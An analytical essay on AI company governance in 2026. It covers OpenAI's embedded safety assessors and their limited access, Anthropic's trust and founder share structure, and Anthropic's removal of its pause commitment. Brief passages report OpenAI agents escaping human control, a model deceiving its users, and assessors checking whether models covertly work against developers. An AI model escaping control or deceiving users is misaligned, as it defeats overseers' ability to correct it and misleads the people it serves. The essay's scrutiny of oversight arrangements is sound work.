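OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't publish. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure, and most companies would dismiss an employee who shared that with outsiders without permission. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, declined to take a side because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom. His caution was sensible in early October, and nothing either side has published since has settled the matter.

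None of the three groups that received the letter appears to have answered it publicly. The Safety and Security Committee has a strong interest in finding out whether OpenAI punished three safety researchers for doing their jobs, even if it regards staff discipline as management's business. Safety researchers are among the few people who could tell the committee if management's information were wrong. The committee could ask to see the investigation and then say in a sentence whether the evidence supported the company, without revealing secrets.

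### The embedded assessors

The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR, but on November 16 the company announced agreements with METR and three other embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with continuing access. The table draws on Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the assessors' own announcements.

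| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; accepts no payment |
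| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than oversight, because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. The other three have a better claim to be checking the company on the public's behalf, although OpenAI has considerable control over what they can publish.

Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and request delays. The principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September had already included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often accept such delays because publishing a flaw before the company has fixed it helps attackers. This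 reason for delay is much weaker if the finding is that managers ignored a warning.

Apollo negotiated terms that bar OpenAI from redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable and allow Apollo to explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish material based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

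Transluce accepted a tighter limit in that it cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The public would therefore learn nothing from Transluce about a dangerous model that OpenAI hasn't released. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report. That may be the most useful term, because it gives directors who can halt a release a source of information that management doesn't control.

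All of this falls short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce described its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

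That is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but Altman could have called it a pilot on September 12, when the lack of standards was just as obvious. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls short of Altman's own pledge, which OpenAI did not mention when it announced the agreements. OpenAI will have kept the promise late if it widens the access in 2027. Otherwise, it will have replaced a strong commitment with a weaker one without announcing the change.

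Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. In early December, however, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). The agreed first stage was to include several models and the records of systems that monitor them, so the complaint is serious if Meinke is right.

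### Opportunism or new evidence?

Altman's critics can explain his record by assuming that he supports whatever is popular with his audience. In 2023, when senators were alarmed about AI, he proposed a licensing agency. In 2025 the committee's chairman disliked prior approval, and Altman opposed it too. By September 2026 the Hugging Face incident had frightened the public, Anthropic had promised to let evaluators in, its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for pacing. Altman then expressed support for evaluator access, an industry slowdown and pacing.

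A more charitable explanation is that Altman changed his position because the facts changed. In 2023, agents escaping human control were mostly a theoretical worry, but in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents escaped it. A chief executive who took that seriously would want outside evaluators and common standards, and would cancel a model that deceived its users.

Altman's statements in September 2026 don't show which of these explanations is right, because the incident gave him both new evidence and a public relations problem. His earlier changes are more revealing. Models became far more capable between 2023 and 2025, which by his own argument to the Senate should have strengthened the case for licensing. No one had discovered that superintelligence would be easy to control, so that can't explain the missing computing power. Opportunism, or at least a willingness to put other goals ahead of safety,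 fits the record of those years better. The evidence for 2026 is more balanced, since the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the charitable explanation but the narrow access for assessors counts against it.

Internal records would help most. If emails or board minutes from before July 2026 show Altman arguing for outside evaluators, he was not just copying Anthropic. If he first raised the idea in the days after Anthropic's announcement, he probably was. The findings of the investigation into Korbak, Wang and Balesni also matter, because their dismissal would be compatible with a sincere wish to open the company up if they had given away trade secrets with no bearing on safety, but not if they had mostly told METR what it needed to know.

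Outsiders who can't see those records can watch what Altman does when caution is unpopular, because an opportunist would then have little reason to be cautious. For example, he could tell a hostile Senate committee what he told the Security Council, or give Apollo and METR more access after they have published something damaging.

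## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders' voting control

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to require it. For more protection, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without financial stakes in Anthropic that elects a majority of its board. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also gave its seven co-founders a special share with 50.1% of the general vote. Together, the trust and the founders can defeat any outside investor. If they disagree, the outcome depends largely on who fills one of the board's seven seats.

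### How the trust began

Anthropic announced in 2023 that it would hand part of the shareholders' power over the board to a trust of five "financially disinterested" people. They would select and remove a growing portion of the board, and ultimately a majority, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Their power comes from Class T stock, which carries no right to profits. Under the original timetable, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached certain fundraising milestones.

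The trustees also have a right to advance notice of board actions that may materially affect the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter, lists examples such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to object but no veto, so they would have to stop the plan through the directors they elect. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes a broader power to block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. That may be shorthand for the trust's influence over the board or refer to a right in one of the trust's private agreements.

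It is also unclear who could make the trustees do their job. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can take a careless trustee to court. The LTBT is a "purpose trust", which exists to achieve a goal rather than to benefit particular people, so enforcement depends on the terms of its own documents.

Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abrogate the trust, and Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. One commenter on the essay argued that investors such as Google and Amazon must have more power than the trust, or they would not have invested. Another fairly replied that people do invest even when they see a real chance of losing everything, but only the text of the agreement could have settled the argument.

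By October 2026 the trust elected directors to four of the board's seven seats. loops found nothing in the charter that allowed other shareholders to override the trust, and converting Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any override would therefore have to be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still private in early October, as was a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust could choose as directors.

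The trust was also slow to use its right to a board majority. Jay Kreps left one of its four board seats in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. During those months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three by the shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the trust was supposed to oversee, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

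### Five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026. On November 18, it priced its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for an IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

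Those investors bought only one of Anthropic's five classes of common stock, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The table summarises the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
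| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote is fixed, so it does not shrink when Anthropic issues more stock. An investor who bought every Class A share would still lose a vote by 49.9% to 50.1%. Without the special share, the founders' own holdings would have given them only a limited voice among public shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The special share covers shareholder proposals and the election of ordinary directors, but not of Class T directors.

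Anthropic's seven founders include Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is the company's president and chairs its board. The founders jointly hold the special share through a limited liability company (LLC). A chief executive who lost the other founders' confidence might therefore lose the benefit of the 50.1%, depending on the LLC's internal rules.

These terms largely address the worry about Google and Amazon. The two companies are probably among the strategic partners with Class N stock, and if so, they have no ordinary vote on those shares. The shares generally gain votes only when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, and even then the founders can outvote the buyer. The partners can still put pressure on Anthropic as suppliers, because it needs their computing power.

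### The seventh seat

Anthropic states in the S-1 that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the board. But the trust elects only three of the seven directors on its own, and the other shareholders elect three, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control.

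Stock exchange rules would normally stop founders from controlling such a committee. Nasdaq requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has most of the power to elect directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust's power therefore allowed a founder to join the committee that can reject the trust's nominee.

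The exception appears to weaken Anthropic's 2023 promise that the trust would come to select and remove a majority of the board. According to loops, the charter before the offering let the trust elect four of the seven directors, with no committee involved. The trust now chooses three freely and needs the founders' agreement for the fourth. Its earlier power may have been more limited than it looked, because the private voting agreement could already have restricted its choices.

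Anthropic at least made the change openly, in a filing that carries legal liability. Its stated reason for giving the founders so much voting power is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may well be true today, but it is a weak reason to give them a say over the trust's fourth director, because an independent trust is most useful if the founders turn out to be poor stewards.

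The trustees could probably have refused any reduction in the trust's rights. Under Delaware law, a charter amendment that harms the special rights of one class of stock normally needs that class's approval, and the trust holds all the Class T stock. If the offering did reduce the trust's rights, the trustees presumably agreed to the change.

### A dispute over the chief executive

Suppose the three directors whom the trust alone elects want to replace Dario Amodei because they have concluded that he ignored a serious safety warning, but the other founders want him to stay. Assume that every board seat is filled and that a majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive, as is usual in Delaware. The three directors elected by the ordinary shareholders won their seats through the founders' votes, so assume they support him.

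1. **The board votes.** The trust's three directors need a fourth vote, which only the seventh director can supply. With it they dismiss Amodei by four votes to three, and without it they lose by the same margin. If he had to abstain because of a conflict of interest, a seventh director who supported him would still produce a three-three tie, and a tied motion normally fails.
2. **If the motion fails, the trust tries to change the board.** It can replace its own three directors, but that only gives it the same three votes again. It can propose a different seventh director, but the nominating committee can refuse to remove the present one. The founders have then won.
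3. **If the motion passes, the founders try to change the board.** Their 50.1% allows them to replace the three ordinary directors, who were already on their side. It doesn't allow them to remove the trust's three, and they can't install a seventh director whom the trust hasn't nominated. Nor can they easily amend the charter, since the board has to propose an amendment and they have just lost control of the board.
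4. **The founders turn to the employees.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If enough employees support Amodei, the founders can probably bring him back.

To replace Amodei, the trust therefore has to win over the seventh director and keep the employees from siding with the founders, who can block the change with support from either.

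The employees would not be impartial, because many presumably own shares, and the share price would probably fall if the board dismissed a founder who had led the company to a $1.5 trillion valuation. OpenAI's staff, who also had shares to protect, got Sam Altman back in 2023 just by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and would also have a vote.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, also sees limits to the trust's power. He told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with how the directors run the company will have to make the effort to remove them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

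These terms have a reasonable defence. OpenAI's directors acted in a hurry in 2023, on evidence they had barely checked, and a rule requiring them to persuade one person acceptable to both sides might have helped. If the trust's directors can't convince such a person that a safety warning was serious, their case may be weak.

That defence depends on the seventh director being independent of both sides. A committee the founders control can reject anyone who seems likely to vote against them, and it may not have to approve a replacement at all. If the seat stays empty, the board splits three to three, and the trust's directors cannot dismiss anyone.

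### After the founders leave

The seven founders' special share disappears once most of them are gone, and the board then divides into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. Many companies once used staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer could replace only about a third of the directors each year. Most large American companies now elect every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders.

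Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The founders would then no longer hold 50.1% of the general vote, and the staggered terms would slow any investor who tried to take their place.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired that stock, directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions are a poor substitute for the trust, because the law gives directors so much freedom in how they balance public benefit against profit.

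Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the plan works, Anthropic may face its most dangerous decisions within a few years, while the founders are still there and the trust is at its weakest.

### Who the trustees are

Existing trustees choose new ones for one-year terms, in consultation with Anthropic. Trustees hold no equity in the company, and Anthropic says it designed their arrangements to minimise their exposure to its financial performance. This removes the most obvious reason to favour releasing a model quickly. But a one-year term is short, and if Anthropic's opinion carries weight in the consultation, a trustee who caused trouble might find it hard to get another term.

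As of late October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026
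- Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defence and technology, and who joined in October

The vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move shows that a trustee without equity can still benefit from good relations with management, though there is no evidence that he was lenient with the company in the hope of a job. Banning trustees from working for Anthropic for a few years after they leave the trust would remove doubt about their motives and have few drawbacks.

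In the S-1, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it intends trustees to have, but none of the four current trustees made a career in that field. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Mowshowitz calls the present trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a similar criticism of the board, that at least one of the trust's appointees had no visible focus on catastrophic risk.

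The objection is only partly convincing. The trustees choose directors and do not approve individual models, so they need to recognise good judgment more often than read test results. Bernanke also ran an independent central bank, which gives him rare experience of one remedy for time inconsistency. But the Federal Reserve has its own economists and sets interest rates itself, whereas the trustees are part-time and the directors and managers make any decisions about models.

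In the dispute over the chief executive, the trustees would have to decide whether the safety warning was serious enough to justify a fight with the founders. Anthropic has consulted the trust on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy and given trustees its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards before release. Because the company writes those reports, they are least useful when the trustees doubt management. Critics have suggested that the trust hire its own technical staff, whom Anthropic could not dismiss. That would probably help more than adding one AI researcher to the trust.

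Anthropic's directors have a closer view of the company. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan works in an industry where regulators can stop a profitable product for safety reasons.

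### What the trust has done so far

The trust is not publicly known to have refused management anything. The most obvious occasion to do so came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a slightly better record, having formally requested delays twice.

No refusal by the trustees is known, perhaps because they agreed with management, changed its plans in private, or lacked the power or the will to object. Zachary Robinson, one of the first trustees, said when he left that he was grateful Anthropic "remains in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". His praise is some evidence that the trustees found the founders sincere, but it doesn't show what they would have done if they had not.

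The trustees also contribute a closing commentary of about two pages to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses how well it has served its mission. Anthropic has promised to publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. Because the commentary appears in the company's own document, trustees who had lost confidence in management would need a way to publish without its help.

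Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take Anthropic's progress "on faith". Her evidence includes proteins that Claude, the company's AI model, designed from scratch, and more than 33,000 serious software flaws that security teams found with it. These results benefit the public, but they also advertise Claude, so they are not evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue for its mission.

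Anthropic measures itself against five goals, which it calls pillars. The first, according to its *Public Benefit Report* page, is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and the second is that safe practice becomes universal and is backed by law. The third includes democracies holding the lead in AI. It could conflict with the first two, because a trustee committed to that goal might support a faster release to stay ahead of China. A trustee could therefore protect Anthropic's mission without protecting its safety commitments. OpenAI's mission-only rule is ambiguous in much the same way.

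### Protection from investors, and from founders

The structure protects the company best against pressure from investors. Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's offer in 2022 because the price was so high, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer on grounds of public benefit, and no shareholder outside the founding group could vote them out for doing so.

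Some law scholars consider that a danger in itself. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard wrote a paper on the risks of "mission guardians" who can override investors. Its title refers to Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent board sued the company's owner, Unilever. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever had such guardians, including Anthropic. One of the other two ended in spectacular failure, and the other had already broken down once.

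Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and an ice cream company is very different from one whose product might help somebody make a pathogen. Investors in Anthropic also knew the terms when they bought. But the scholars are right that guardians who answer to nobody can make mistakes that harm other people. The LTBT's critics have the opposite worry, that the trust is too weak to override anyone who matters. Both groups could be right, because the trust and the founders together have almost complete power over investors, while the trust alone has little power over the founders.

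The importance of the second weakness depends on how much one trusts the founders. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These pledges make greed less likely to drive a safety decision, but they don't remove the desire to win, and a founder who expects to do good with the money has a moral reason to want more of it.

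The founders also face commercial pressure that their voting rights can't block. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to computing power by early November. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's level of $17 billion. A long pause would leave Anthropic paying for chips it had much less use for, no matter who elected the board.

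The S-1 is mixed evidence of how the founders would respond. In it, Anthropic defines its public benefit as building and running advanced AI responsibly, for the lasting good of humanity. Yet Mowshowitz found that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Lawyers write these documents to avoid liability, so some blandness is normal. Still, Anthropic had a good opportunity to warn investors that it might one day give up a great deal of their money for safety, and a company that expected to do so would have had a strong legal reason to warn them. Rijo reported that an amendment in early November added text on AI safety.

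Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Gadinis expects public ownership to help outsiders judge how Anthropic does on that test, because investors will ask more questions and Anthropic will want to answer them. He is probably right about finances and known risks, but the trustees and the founders both have reasons to keep any disagreement between them private until one side has won.

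## Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the frontier safety framework first published in September 2023. The new version, 3.0, left out the company's pause commitment, its promise to stop training or releasing more capable models until stated safeguards were in place. That promise had never yet forced Anthropic to stop anything. On the same day, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Dario Amodei until that Friday to lift two limits on what the military could do with Anthropic's AI. Amodei refused that week, which would soon have serious consequences for the company.

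### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely copying the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 covered models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Each higher level required stronger safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

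Anthropic promised to test a model for dangerous abilities every time the effective computing power behind it quadrupled, and at least every three months. It designed the tests so that a model would fail one before it became dangerous. If a model failed and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

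Anthropic had also considered competitors. It measured a model's danger against what people could already do with tools such as search engines. To avoid a "race to the bottom", a footnote excluded other companies' language models from that baseline, so a rival's dangerous model would not justify a dangerous Claude. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

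In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of a policy it was "unilaterally adopting". The word "unilaterally" became important in 2026, when the main dispute was whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause alone.

### How the exception grew

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the exception for competitors had become much wider. Under a footnote to version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold,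 or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk itself. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

The 2023 footnote had ruled out almost exactly this reasoning. Anyone who read only the opening summary in 2024 or 2025 would not have known that Anthropic had changed its mind.

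Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy in 2025. In March it dropped a promise to define each safety level before training models that reached the one below. On May 14 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to prevent sophisticated insiders, such as engineers with access to the model weights, from stealing them. Anthropic explained that the biological threat it had in mind involved many people misusing an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that threat. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it, since it first activated ASL-3 that same month. When it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to need ASL-3 protections, a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* was already criticizing the company's wider retreat from its commitments.

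The table compares three versions on the two points that matter most for a pause.

| Version | If the required safeguards aren't ready | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Use equally strong interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards if it says so publicly |
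| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general duty to pause; publish the risks and the reasons for going ahead | Anthropic delays only in two defined situations |

### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two lists nearly match for AI that could help someone with a science degree make a known biological weapon. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, including the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, whatever its rivals do.

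The lists diverge for more powerful systems. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not steal or misuse the model, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work that AI checks for trouble, and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. These steps are useful, but none of them requires Anthropic to reach the standard it recommends, and it wrote of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

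Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defined as able to compress two years of AI progress into one:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong safety argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every close competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

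Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, which is the situation people worry about most. In the first section's pathogen example, the pressure to release came from a rival close behind, and under version 3.0 the presence of that rival would also free Anthropic from any duty to wait. The promises are also hard to apply, because companies hide their best unreleased models from one another, and Anthropic concedes that it will often be unable to tell which situation it is in.

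The other new elements are about disclosure. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and does not treat them as hard commitments. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In it, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the company is going ahead partly because others would do the same, it must compare its precautions with theirs and list what it has done to raise the alarm.

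Normally the chief executive and a designated safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approve these reports. But if the argument about competitors plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. This gives the trustees a veto when the company relies heavily on the excuse outsiders should trust least. The veto is weakened, however, because management drafts the report and so decides first whether the argument played a "major role".

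Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model *and* Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. When review is required, the terms are good. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see almost everything, and they can publish their disagreements. Williams and Freund still conclude that Anthropic largely evaluates itself.

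Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective April 2, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where no rule required it. This doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, since any company is free to pause, although it did delay a model later in the year. Also on April 2, according to the version history kept by Anthropic (2026), it declared that it had achieved two Roadmap goals, which were to *launch* the ambitious security projects and to finish an internal report on data retention. Meeting both within six weeks suggests that they weren't very ambitious, though Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

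Version 3.2, on April 29, was a more substantial improvement. It let the trust request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8.

### Who could have refused

Under the rules in force in February, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the RSP, and the board approved them "in consultation with" the trust. The board could therefore have rejected version 3.0 with an ordinary vote. The trustees could only advise, unless they used their power over board seats.

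The directors could have rejected the proposal with relatively little disruption. The old policy would have stayed in force, and they would not have had to dismiss a chief executive. The decision was not holding up any model, and they had plenty of time, since the proposal's main author had been pushing for it for a year. Their approval suggests they agreed with the proposal, or at least did not think the old promise was worth a quarrel with management.

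### Karnofsky's case for the change

That author was Holden Karnofsky, who worked with the evaluation group METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he has a large personal interest in the company's success. He explains his own reasons, which differ somewhat from the company's, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

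Karnofsky says he never meant these policies to make one company stop while others carried on. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards faster, to test ideas that governments could later turn into law, and to create agreement about the risks. METR advised companies to include an escape clause in case competitors were reckless, in its first post on the subject, published a week after version 1.0 took effect. This is good evidence of what Karnofsky intended, but version 1.0 had no such clause, only a much narrower exception, and Anthropic told the British government that it was acting unilaterally. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

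Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic could no longer keep the promise without stopping development. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The safeguards would then have to withstand government-backed attackers, and he sees no way to build them in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that RAND's top security level, SL5, is "currently not possible".

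The example is slightly misleading because Williams and Freund equate the old policy's next security standard, ASL-4, with SL4, the level below, although Anthropic had warned that its highest research threshold might require more than ASL-4. A more basic objection is that a promise to pause if the safeguards aren't ready is meant for exactly that situation. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that higher levels might require research breakthroughs, and gave this as the reason it might have to pause. Discovering in 2026 that the safeguards were very hard to build confirmed what it had expected.

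Karnofsky's case depends on whether pausing alone would do any good. He thinks it would usually do harm, because some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity. He also doesn't expect it to alarm governments, because of what he calls the "grey zone", in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its model would help novices make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that a company that stopped work on evidence like that would appear to be raising a false alarm.

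The grey zone exists, and it is probably the most important thing Anthropic learned between 2023 and 2026. But how much a pause would achieve depends on Anthropic's lead. If two rivals will release equally dangerous models next month, waiting delays the danger by a month at most, but if they are a year behind, it could delay it by most of a year. Version 3.0 allows for this, since Anthropic still promises to wait when it is clearly ahead. Karnofsky also grants that stopping alone might one day be the best option, but he doesn't think anyone can write down the right conditions in advance.

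Karnofsky makes a more original argument about honesty. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have halted the business, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself. His account deserves weight because it is embarrassing for an insider to admit this. But that pressure is at least as good a reason to take the decision away from people with a stake in the answer as it is to remove the consequence. Anthropic removed the consequence and left the decision with its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

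Karnofsky thinks a company will work just as hard toward a goal it can miss without having to stop. The old policy's best result was a set of strong defences against people who try to trick Claude into helping with weapons. Building them required cooperation from teams all over the company. He thinks the threat of a halt contributed little to this, and that what mattered most was everyone knowing that this was a public goal that leadership supported. He compares the Roadmap to a runner who does better aiming for a personal best than for a world record. The comparison is fair, but the one clear success came while the threat of a halt was still in place, so nobody can yet say how much the threat contributed.

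Finally, he defends the timing by arguing that changing the policy early, on principle, would look better than scrapping it at the last moment, and he says he did not believe that current models posed a high catastrophic risk. That counts in the company's favour. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a lower research threshold, the ability to do all of an entry-level Anthropic researcher's work. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, which version 3.0 then removed.

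Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause. Anthropic already had the required security. It would also have needed to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of its models pursuing their own goals to an acceptable level, and it had just published a report on Opus 4.6 that made part of that case. So no particular model depended on the change, though Anthropic made it when its thresholds had begun to matter.

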